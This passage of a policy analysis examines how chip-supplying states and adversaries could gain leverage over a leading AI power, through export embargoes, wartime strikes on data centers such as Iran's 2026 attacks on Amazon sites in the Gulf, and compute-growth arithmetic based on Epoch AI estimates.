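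China began allowing some exports again in November, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. The concession was incomplete because a Dutch court had separately removed the chief executive, and its decision stood. Nexperia's European side had meanwhile stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants, so they were running short too. The Netherlands had ASML throughout the dispute but didn't use it to make China back down.

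### How the cases compare

| Case | Cost to the sender | Speed | Substitutes | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan against South Korea, 2019 | About $64 million a year in hydrogen fluoride sales, plus boycotts | Buying changed within a month, but chip output held up | New hydrogen fluoride suppliers within months; photoresist from a Japanese venture in Belgium | A compensation plan in 2023, under a new president |
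| Taiwan against Huawei and SMIC, 2025 | Small, since American rules already blocked many sales | Little immediate effect | China's own fabs, with older technology | None requested |
| Taiwan against South Africa, 2025 | Almost nothing, since the rules never took effect | A request for talks within two days | Untested | Talks only |
| China against the United States, 2025 | Lost magnet sales and the risk of a 100% tariff | Factory stoppages within weeks | Very few | Relief from some tariffs and export controls |
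| China against the Netherlands over Nexperia, 2025 | Idle capacity at Chinese plants | Car production cuts within weeks | Available, but slow to approve | The Dutch suspended their order |

Japan, Taiwan and China all suffered little harm from their own restrictions, so that doesn't explain who succeeded. China's restrictions caused shortages for its targets, and China kept the restrictions in place until it got an offer. It could also withstand retaliation better than Japan or Taiwan could, because it doesn't depend on its target for protection. This supports Dylan's view that a chokepoint is useful only to a state that can endure the consequences of using it.

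The comparison has limits. China wanted Washington to withdraw recent measures, which is a smaller demand than asking it to give up a lead in AI. A chip cut-off would also leave existing data centers running, whereas a car factory without magnets stops within weeks. But Japan never really tried to cut off supplies to South Korea's fabs, so nobody knows how Seoul would have responded.

### Whether the suppliers could act together

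A joint threat by Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands to cut off supplies would cover nearly every difficult stage of making an AI processor. But each country's cutoff would affect American AI companies at a different time, and each country would risk something different.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When data centers would notice | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Finished processors | Within weeks | American help against China |
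| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | When packaging plants used up their stocks | American protection, tariffs and equipment for its fabs |
| Japan | Photoresist and other materials | Within about six months, when stored photoresist expired | American protection and its sales to Korean and Taiwanese fabs |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and service | After months or years | Sales, and American parts for ASML |

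Taiwan would have to confront Washington almost alone for the first few weeks, while a Dutch refusal to ship new machines would have little effect that soon. Japan's materials go largely to fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, so withholding them would also hurt two of its partners before it hurt any American company. The group would do better to restrict finished processors and memory, with Japan and the Netherlands sharing the losses through large payments to Taiwan and South Korea, agreed in advance.

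Recent behaviour gives little sign of such solidarity. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, after Japan's prime minister suggested that her country might get involved in a war over Taiwan. Two days later, South Korea said it would look for alternatives to Japanese materials that the ban might affect. "There isn't much we can do right now," President Lee told reporters. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that Japan might lose some Korean customers because of Chinese pressure.

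Suppliers can also profit from one another's restrictions. When Japan and the Netherlands tightened their chip export controls in early 2025, a Korean trade-security institute thought this might create openings for South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*. Researchers at ORF Middle East, a think tank, want Japan and South Korea to join the United Arab Emirates and India in building an alternative to ASML's machines. That might make those countries more independent, but it would weaken the Netherlands' main contribution to a joint threat.

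The United States proposed the groups that already bring these suppliers together. Chip-4 was meant to join Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with the United States, and Koo says South Korea approached it cautiously for fear of provoking China. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica while asking Congress to spare ASML. Members could not comfortably use either group to plan restrictions on supplies to the United States.

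Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might be able to promise not to profit from each other's disputes. If Washington punished South Korea with tariffs, for example, Japan and Taiwan could refuse to help move its memory production to the United States. Each government would give up some new business without cutting off existing customers, so the promise would be easier to believe than a threat of an embargo. But it would do little to stop an AI leader in a hurry, and it would not stop Micron from expanding.

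## Attacks on data centers and chip plants in wartime

Attacking data centers, unlike withholding chips, reduces the compute an AI leader already has. In 2026 Iran, a much weaker state than the United States, attacked several data centers owned by the American company Amazon. On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. Before dawn on 1 March, its drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage.

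### What the drones damaged

Amazon first said that falling "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its UAE sites. It blamed drones about 36 hours after first reporting trouble, according to the technology news site The Stack. It then confirmed two direct hits in the UAE and said a drone had struck close to a third site, in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases the water used to put out fires caused further damage, Fortune (2026) reported.

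Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centers that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two of the UAE's three zones at once defeated this design. If each zone has a 1 percent chance of a disabling accident in a given year, and accidents are independent, two particular zones will both have one in the same year once in 10,000 years on average, but an enemy can attack both on the same morning. The third zone kept working, although some of its services depended on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

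People in the Gulf had trouble using banking, payment and delivery apps, and companies lost access to business software. Amazon's customers there also included government bodies (The National, 2026). Services in the UAE were still disrupted on 11 March, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

In mid-September Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was still offline after damage to several zones. Most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

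The attacks hurt Amazon's customers in the Gulf much more than they hurt American computing, so if Iran wanted to deprive the United States of computing power, it achieved almost nothing. Haranas reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, even though its Bahrain region was offline. Amazon also planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure.

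### What Iran said it was doing

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces, had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to learn how such centers supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon declined to comment on this claim. Amazon's own account, that a drone landed near the site, is consistent with either a near miss or an attack on something else.

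The two UAE hits look more deliberate. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly likely that Iran chose those targets, because its other attacks in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is hard to miss. A doctoral student at Georgia Tech was less sure that the strikes involved much planning. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. The data centers may have been targets of opportunity, since they are large, fragile and have no air defences of their own.

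The American military uses AWS. Kahn cites reports that it ran Anthropic's AI model Claude on Amazon's cloud to assess intelligence and identify targets during the war. But there is no public evidence that the Gulf sites did any of this work. Just Security points out that American rules normally require military data to stay in the United States or on military property, so storing it at these sites would have needed special permission. RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly didn't know whether the sites served the American or Israeli military.

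RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, warn companies that work with the American military, and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. None of these aims required the data centers to have any military use.

### The threats came afterwards

Iran's March strikes on data centers were punishment for a war that had already begun. Iran isn't known to have threatened data centers before it attacked them, so the strikes weren't the result of a failed deterrent threat against that kind of target. In RUSI's account, the first list of American technology companies as "legitimate targets" came after the strikes.

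| Date in 2026 | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE | Amazon confirmed it |
| 1–2 March | A drone damages an Amazon data center in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed the damage; only Iran says it was deliberate |
| 11 March | A missile hits a data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran | Press report; apparently an American or Israeli strike |
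| 31 March | Iran threatens American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia | Iranian state media published the threat |
| 1 April | A drone hits an Amazon data center in Bahrain | Press report |
| 2 April | Iran attacks an Oracle data center in Dubai | Iranian claim |
| April | Iran threatens Stargate UAE, an AI data center under construction | Iran's armed forces published a video |
| 21 July | Cruise missiles destroy Amazon's main site in Bahrain | Iranian claim |

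Around the time of the missile strike in Tehran, Iran's Tasnim news agency announced that its list of legitimate targets was growing because the conflict was becoming an "infrastructure war", according to the Lebanese digital-rights group SMEX. The announcement may have been meant to deter more attacks on Iranian data centers, or just to justify attacks Iran had already planned.

After 1 March it was clear that Iran was willing to hit a data center, but its threats didn't give the companies much reason to change their behavior. Iran accused them of supporting military operations and warned their employees to leave, but it didn't offer any company a believable way to make itself safe. It had also attacked sites in the UAE, which hadn't started the war.

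The threats had no visible effect on American conduct either. A ceasefire interrupted the fighting, but President Trump declared it over in July. American forces then bombed Iran for ten nights in a row, which they said was meant to weaken its ability to attack commercial shipping (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). RUSI thought Iran was putting economic pressure on its enemies mainly by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil. Any leverage Iran had over Washington probably came mostly from oil and shipping.

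Iran said the July attack on Amazon was retaliation for an American strike on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed the attack, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) noted that Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months. Even if the missiles hit, they could hardly have made the outage worse. Iran could no longer use the threat of an attack there as leverage because it had already carried out that threat in the spring.

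Iran still had a more valuable target in Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project whose backers include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. An Iranian video showed a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Iran isn't known to have attacked it, perhaps to save it for later or because a construction site made a poor target.

### Whether investors left the Gulf

*UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes speakers at a June forum who said that big companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region. Three months later, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. That is more than twice the combined data center capacity of the six Gulf monarchies, which *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* puts at 2 gigawatts. The campus was meant to fill a single 10-square-mile site near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American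 troops and that Iran attacked during the war.

The UAE will now probably spread most of its AI data center project over several sites, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains and adding missile and drone defences. The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, was going ahead with some extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

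Dispersal makes a threat less damaging. If the 5 gigawatts were spread evenly over twenty sites, an enemy able to successfully attack four of them could disable 1 gigawatt, whereas a successful attack on a single campus might disable most of the total. But the UAE would have to defend twenty sites instead of one, and they would probably cost more to build.

In September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the fifth of the campus it was expected to use, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may be one reason, but OpenAI had also not signed in the nine months between the project's announcement and the start of the war.

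Owners would struggle to recover their losses after another attack. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, and Tech Policy Press argues that claims against the governments responsible are very unlikely to succeed. It cites a tribunal's ruling that the United States owed nothing to a British telegraph company whose cables it had cut during the 1898 war with Spain, partly because the company also carried Spanish government messages. Data centers also serve governments, so the same reasoning could apply to them. If investors have to bear this risk themselves, they will probably demand cheaper land and power, or government guarantees, before they build within range of Iran.

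The strikes therefore seem to have made the Gulf a more expensive place to build AI data centers without driving companies away. This hurts the UAE, which had promised to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. It is a smaller problem for the United States, whose companies can build elsewhere.

### Chip plants in Russia and Israel

Ukraine has attacked Russian chip plants to reduce the number of missiles Russia can make. On 22 June 2026, its cruise missiles hit the Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant, which describes itself as one of Russia's largest silicon foundries. The strike killed at least five people and wounded dozens more, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026). The regional governor acknowledged severe damage to the building but said most employees had reached a shelter in time.

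The Taiwanese news site TechNews reported in *烏克蘭精確攻擊俄羅斯半導體工廠，已遭台灣列入制裁名單工廠難以恢復生產* (2026) that a Ukrainian attack had badly damaged the main production building of a Russian semiconductor plant, and that the plant would find it hard to resume production because it is under Taiwanese sanctions. On 7 July Ukraine hit another leading Russian manufacturer, Kremniy El in Bryansk. The Ukrainian General Staff was still assessing the results when Алєксєєв (2026) reported the attack in *Сили оборони вдарили по підприємствах ВПК РФ у Брянській області*. Neither side has given production figures showing how much output Russia lost, or for how long.

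Ukraine was already at war when it struck these chip plants, and the strikes were attempts at denial. They could succeed by leaving Russia with fewer missile parts, even if its leaders didn't change their minds. The plants make chips for weapons and power equipment rather than AI processors, so the strikes are weak evidence of how a country leading in AI would react to losing its main chip supplier.

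These cases suggest that the owner's access to replacement equipment affects how long the damage lasts. Amazon can order new servers from its usual suppliers, while a Russian plant under sanctions has to find sellers willing to break the rules or make do with other machines. If one of TSMC's fabs were destroyed, the company would be somewhere in between, because its suppliers would want to help but it would have to wait for ASML to build new EUV machines.

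Iran also threatened Intel, which has a large fab at Kiryat Gat in Israel. TechSpot and the Georgia Tech article describe threats against companies and their employees across the region, not against that fab in particular. The fab makes Intel's own processors, so its loss would hurt Intel and the Israeli economy but wouldn't stop the supply of Nvidia's AI chips.

### Why the Gulf attacks would be hard to repeat in America

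Iran could reach Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain with cheap drones because both countries are just across the Gulf. Those sites were regional cloud centers, whereas American companies keep most of their biggest AI training sites in the United States. A distant middle power would need long-range missiles, saboteurs inside the country or a very effective cyberattack to disable the US sites. Physical strikes on data centers are already near the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, even between great powers.

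Iran also had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace would. In the earlier sabotage example, a middle power at peace would gain 10 but expect to lose 30 to retaliation. A state under heavy bombardment would also gain 10, but it might expect the attack to raise its total losses only from 100 to 105, for a net gain of 5. The Gulf strikes are good evidence that a weaker state will attack data centers once it is fighting for survival, but poor evidence that South Korea or the Netherlands would do so over access to AI.

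An attack on American soil would probably also bring much heavier retaliation than damage to an Amazon building in the UAE. Even the strikes in the Gulf left Iran diplomatically isolated. On 11 March the UN Security Council voted 13–0 to demand that Iran stop attacking its neighbours, according to an NDTV opinion piece. A middle power that depends on trade and alliances would suffer more from isolation than Iran did.

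American companies could lose some of the protection of distance by using data centers in the Gulf. If OpenAI took a fifth of the planned UAE campus, it would have about 1 gigawatt of computing power within reach of Iranian drones. That could give Iran more leverage over American AI than it had in March, though OpenAI would presumably keep its most important work in the United States if it expected another war.

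### When the law allows an attack

The law of war lets armed forces attack military objectives but not civilian objects. A data center is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. According to Just Security, a data center running an army's targeting software would meet both conditions. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon wouldn't be enough, because the data center itself must be in military use, or almost certain to be later.

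The law requires an attacker to work out what a building is for before bombing it, and to treat it as civilian if in doubt. Iran's stated reason for the Bahrain strike therefore counts against it. If the Amazon sites had no military use, present or planned, the attacks on them were illegal. Just Security says public information isn't enough for a final judgement. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts part of the blame on Washington for mixing commercial and military uses of such facilities.

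Military and civilian users now commonly share data centers because armed forces collect more data than their own computers can process and rent commercial ones. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls this a "dual-use trap", because the same data center might serve both hospitals and military targeting systems. Under the prevailing view, military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. But the attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

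Governments disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian servers in the same building as a military target, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would. The American view makes it easier for an enemy to justify attacking a data center where an American company serves both soldiers and civilians. Under either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries from the loss of services such as medical care, but not inconvenience.

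If a military keeps copies of its data at five sites, destroying one site gives the attacker little advantage, so a given amount of civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the further questions of whether the data itself can be a military objective and when people who work at a data center might lose their protection as civilians.

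Governments can reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military work in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated defence data center, so North Korean attacks on it in 2017 didn't affect civilian data. But separate buildings are clearer targets. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar quoted by The Intercept (2026), said a data center supporting the Pentagon's shared cloud contract is a lawful target, and several such sites are inside the United States.

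A site that trains a commercial model is harder to justify as a target. According to Just Security, a data center must be supporting military operations now, or be expected to, and having once trained an AI system that armed forces now use isn't enough. A rival's fear that the next model might one day let the United States dominate everyone else probably wouldn't meet that standard. A country at peace would also need a legal right to use force. Iran was willing to attack despite such doubts, but a middle power that usually respects the law would find it harder to convince Washington that it would attack too.

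## How long the leverage lasts as chips accumulate and factories spread

Iran put Amazon's data centers in Bahrain out of service for months, but Amazon kept adding servers in other countries. An AI leader's compute more than doubles every year, so the leader can easily make up for damage to existing sites. For the same reason, it quickly falls behind its own plans if it stops receiving chips.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

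Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting the power used by the rest of the data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the figure at about 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025.

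Chip companies rarely say how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the numbers from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes each quarter's sales of AI hardware, divides them among chip models using remarks in earnings reports, and divides each part by an estimated average price. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China, and 4 million of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Epoch AI's corresponding estimates were 2.54 million and 4.3 million.

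That is close for this kind of work, but Epoch AI has much less evidence about Amazon's chips, and most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. An error in the total matters less here than an error in the growth rate, because the growth rate determines the effect of a cut-off. If Epoch AI missed a fifth of all chips every year, it would still get the growth rate right.

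Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. That estimate covered all available compute since 2022, including the surge of 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

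The nine-month doubling time is for sales of new chips. The installed total has grown a little faster, tripling in 2025, because so few chips remained from before the surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total's growth will gradually slow to the same rate. Using nine months for both therefore slightly understates the effect of a cut-off.

### What a total cut-off would do

Imagine that every delivery to the leader stops and that no installed chip wears out. The leader keeps the stock it has, S. Without the cut-off it would have had S × 2^(T/9) after T months. It therefore has this fraction of the compute it would otherwise have had:

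2^(−T/9)

This comes to half after nine months, 40 percent after a year and 16 percent after two years.

A leader with 200 million H100-equivalents falls behind its plans exactly as fast as one with 20 million, because the larger stock comes with proportionally larger deliveries. A supplier that waits two years to make its threat therefore doesn't lose leverage merely because the leader has accumulated more chips.

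Slower growth weakens the threat, and so does any supply that continues. If a total cut-off would leave the leader with a fraction x of the chips it would otherwise have, an embargo that still lets through a share h of new chips leaves it with x + h(1 − x). That fraction never falls below h, however long the embargo lasts.

| Compute left, as a share of what the leader would have had | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
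|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months (the older estimate) | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| Doubling every 9 months | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| Doubling every 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Doubling every 9 months, 30% of new supply continues | 74% | 58% | 41% |
| Doubling every 9 months, 40% of new supply continues | 78% | 64% | 49% |

Growth in compute could slow for purely financial reasons. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and companies can't double that many more times without a much larger economy. If compute started doubling only every two years, a cut-off would take two years to have the effect it now has in nine months.

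The threat may currently be stronger than the table suggests if chips are measured by what companies use them for. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents, accounting for memory and the connections between chips. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. At that rate, a leader cut off for a year would have only 22 percent of the agent capacity it had expected. But one year of growth doesn't establish a trend, and part of it may come from a one-off improvement in chip design.

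### Wear, and the deadline for using the threat

Epoch AI thinks an AI chip probably lasts three to six years. If every chip lasted exactly four, a leader that stopped receiving new chips would lose about 14 percent of its compute in the first two years, because more than half of its chips would have been less than a year old when deliveries stopped. It would have lost 38 percent by the end of the third year and all of it by the end of the fourth. These losses hardly matter for a threat that has to work within months, but they would matter a great deal to a leader trying to outlast a long embargo, although owners would presumably keep old chips running longer than they do now.

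A large stock does weaken the threat if the leader needs only a certain amount of compute. Suppose AI capable of dominating other countries takes ten times the leader's present compute, though nobody knows the real number. If its compute doubles every nine months, the leader reaches that amount in 30 months, and a cut-off after that comes too late. If the requirement is a hundred times its present compute, the deadline comes only 30 months later. Suppliers can therefore be badly wrong about how much compute dangerous AI needs and still have a fairly good idea of how many years they have.

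### Attacks fade, and embargoes build up

An attack on data centers that destroys a tenth of the leader's compute does immediate harm, but at current growth new deliveries replace the loss in about six weeks. A chip embargo removes no existing compute, but it does more harm every month.

The table applies the formula to threats at different points in the supply chain. The six-month delay for chemicals is based on photoresist, which keeps in storage for roughly six months at most. The other delays are guesses, and each row assumes that nobody else replaces the lost supply.

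| Threat | Delay before it bites | At once | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a tenth of installed compute | None | 90% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Stopping TSMC's fabs and packaging plants | None | 100% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| Withholding memory | 3 months | 100% | 79% | 50% | 20% |
| Withholding chip chemicals | 6 months | 100% | 100% | 63% | 25% |
| Withholding new lithography machines | 12 months | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |

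Lithography machines provide the least leverage because fabs keep the ones they have. The last row assumes that chip deliveries level off after a year. Even that is probably too pessimistic for the leader, since better designs get more computing power out of each wafer.

The leader would also have chips it hadn't yet switched on. If installation takes about three months, around 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. Installing the other 4 million would have kept raising the world's working compute for a while even if every fab had stopped.

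Another producer, Micron, could soften a memory embargo. It earns 18 percent of the revenue from high-bandwidth memory, a rough guide to its share of output. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022. If Washington kept all of Micron's memory for American data centers, that supply would cover about a quarter of what they need, and the leader would have more than 60 percent of its expected compute after a year instead of 50 percent.

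Attackers would also have to hit many sites. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September average about half a percent of the world's AI compute each, so attackers would have to destroy about 20 of them to eliminate a tenth of that compute and cause a six-week delay.

But compute is also concentrating at the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, somewhat faster than the world's total. If this continues, each successful strike will disable more compute. Moving data centers into orbit would put them beyond the reach of most middle powers, but it wouldn't help against an embargo, because a satellite's chips come from the same fabs. It might also increase the leader's dependence on new chips, since technicians can't easily repair broken ones in orbit.

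An attack achieves more alongside an embargo, because the leader can't replace the chips it loses. An embargo alone would leave the leader with 40 percent of its expected compute after a year, and destroying a tenth of its chips as well would lower that to 36 percent. The attack would add only modestly to the embargo's effect, while carrying a large risk of war.

### Compute the leader could reassign

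A bid for dominance would probably come from one or two projects, so the national total may be the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, running other companies' models and renting servers to outside customers.

OpenAI had about 1.7 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running worldwide. American data centers held roughly 11.5 million, if their share was 72 percent. In an emergency, Washington could in principle give OpenAI all of that American compute, nearly seven times what the company had. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it could keep up that growth for around 17 months after chip deliveries stopped.

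No government would take everything, because that would shut down most of the country's cloud computing for AI. But doubling the leading project's compute would still cover six months of growth. Companies already rent compute to each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

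This cushion is shrinking. Anthropic and OpenAI had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025 and were growing faster than everyone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent, double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. A government would then have little other compute to reassign to the leading projects, so an embargo would affect them almost at once. This trend favours the suppliers for at least a few years.

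### Building fabs in America

The Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwan's government called a 40 percent shift of chip capacity to the United States "impossible", according to Reuters reporting cited in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The two percentages may measure different things. If American customers take about 60 percent of TSMC's sales, as they did around 2021, 40 percent of their demand is about a quarter of the company's output. That would make the American goal easier than moving 40 percent of Taiwan's capacity, though still ambitious.

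In January 2026, Taiwan's government agreed to back its companies' $250 billion of American investments with another $250 billion in credit. At about that time, TSMC had one of its six planned Arizona fabs running. Waste was a serious worry when the project began, but the Stimson Center reports that the fab wastes few chips. The center still expects the United States to keep relying on Taiwan for most of its chip supply.

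If the United States did reach 40 percent, and that share held for AI processors, it would have 64 percent of its expected compute a year after a cut-off by Taiwan. But home supply is limited by the production stage with the least domestic capacity. A country that makes 40 percent of its processors at home but packages only 10 percent of its supply there has a home supply of 10 percent, and would have 46 percent of its expected compute after a year. New packaging plants may therefore reduce Taiwan's leverage more than another fab would.

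Taiwan tries to slow the transfer by requiring TSMC's overseas fabs to use processes at least a generation older than its newest at home. The rule helps keep the most valuable work on the island, but it protects less leverage than it might seem to, because AI processors mostly use TSMC's 5/4 and 3 nanometer generations rather than its very latest. A fab that lags by a generation or two can still make useful ones. TSMC's first Japanese fab and its German one add little to the supply of AI processors because TSMC designed them mainly for older chips that carmakers and industrial firms buy.

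Moving fabs to Arizona takes leverage from Taiwan but little from the countries that supply fabs. An American fab still needs ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals. It may also need Chinese materials. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers receive. The Netherlands might gain some leverage, since it could restrict service to fabs on American soil without affecting Taiwan.

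### What a leader could stockpile

A leader's best stockpile is the chips in its existing data centers, because running them doesn't use them up the way British mills used up their cotton in 1861.

Stockpiling finished processors would be a poor use of them. If a leader's stock grew 2.5-fold in a year and it warehoused a tenth of that year's deliveries, the reserve would equal about 6 percent of its stock. If deliveries then stopped, the reserve would cover less than one month of planned growth, and the leader would have gone without those chips in the meantime. Processors are also already scarce. In early 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, described Nvidia's supply chain as constrained, with an order backlog of more than $500 billion. When Chinese approvals held up sales of one chip, Nvidia moved that chip's production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

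Stockpiling a fab's inputs makes more sense. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes a roughly $5 billion industry of specialty gases and chemicals on which the $1 trillion chip industry depends. A year's supply for every fab in the world would therefore cost about half a percent of one year's chip sales, not counting storage. The institute considers American self-sufficiency unrealistic. It recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers that fabs have tested and approved in advance, which it thinks could greatly reduce China's leverage. These measures would also reduce Japan's leverage, though photoresist spoils too quickly to keep a year's reserve.

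The 2026 war with Iran was an unintended test of this. Fabs need helium, and Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's supply, had to stop production. Finding other sources of a scarce material can be slow. The Stimson Center cites Japan's efforts to get rare earths from outside China, which have taken about 15 years.

Memory is probably the best component to stockpile, since it keeps well and packaging plants need it for every processor. But with demand so high, a leader could build a reserve only by making fewer processors now. South Korea would also notice the orders and could infer that Washington expected a dispute.

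### If China keeps its supply

An embargo aimed only at the United States would help China. Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If deliveries to the United States stopped and China's stock kept growing 2.5-fold each year, China would catch up in a little over two years. If suppliers also sent China every chip they would have sold to the United States, China would catch up in seven to eight months.

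China couldn't come close to this pace with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia supplies a little over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, so Huawei's output is about 2.5 percent of new supply. If world supply stopped growing, China would need more than 15 years to match the present American stock with Huawei's chips alone. Huawei plans large increases, but Epoch AI thinks its output could be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even that would be about one and a half times Huawei's 2026 output if Nvidia's output rises 2.5 times a year for two years.

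China's fabs are limited more in how many advanced chips they can make than in whether they can make them. SMIC was selling 7-nanometer chips by July 2022 without any EUV machines. According to ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, export controls have kept SMIC's output of these chips to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, while it had planned for hundreds of thousands. The effect is visible at Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia, which is full of Huawei's own chips but has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

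Smuggling has helped China more than it could help the United States. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute, but only about 5 percent of America's. Smuggling on that scale couldn't replace normal deliveries to a country with as much compute as the United States.

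Freezing deliveries to both the United States and China would preserve the American lead, so Washington would lose less by accepting a joint freeze than an embargo that spared China. A joint freeze would also be easier to enforce than it sounds, because China still depends heavily on foreign chips, memory and machines. The main difficulty would be persuading Beijing to accept permanent second place.

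### Whether AI research can speed up without new chips

An embargo on chips is useless if a leader can reach superintelligence with the chips it already has. Officials in Washington have to consider the same possibility with their own restrictions on China. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a December note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, puts self-improving AI systems at the center of the American debate over chip controls.

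Some people expect rapid progress from software alone because a more efficient model needs fewer chips, so a fixed stock can run more copies of it. If the copies can do AI research, they can find further efficiencies, which allow still more copies. Epoch AI doesn't go that far, but it says companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, and it sees no reason for progress to stop when compute growth slows.

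Sceptics answer that research requires experiments that run on chips. A laboratory that has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month can't run more just because it has ten times as many AI researchers. The researchers could choose better experiments, but if the share that succeeded rose from 5 to 10 percent, progress would double, which is far short of tenfold. Some methods also work in small tests and fail in large models, so a laboratory can't always learn what it needs from small tests.

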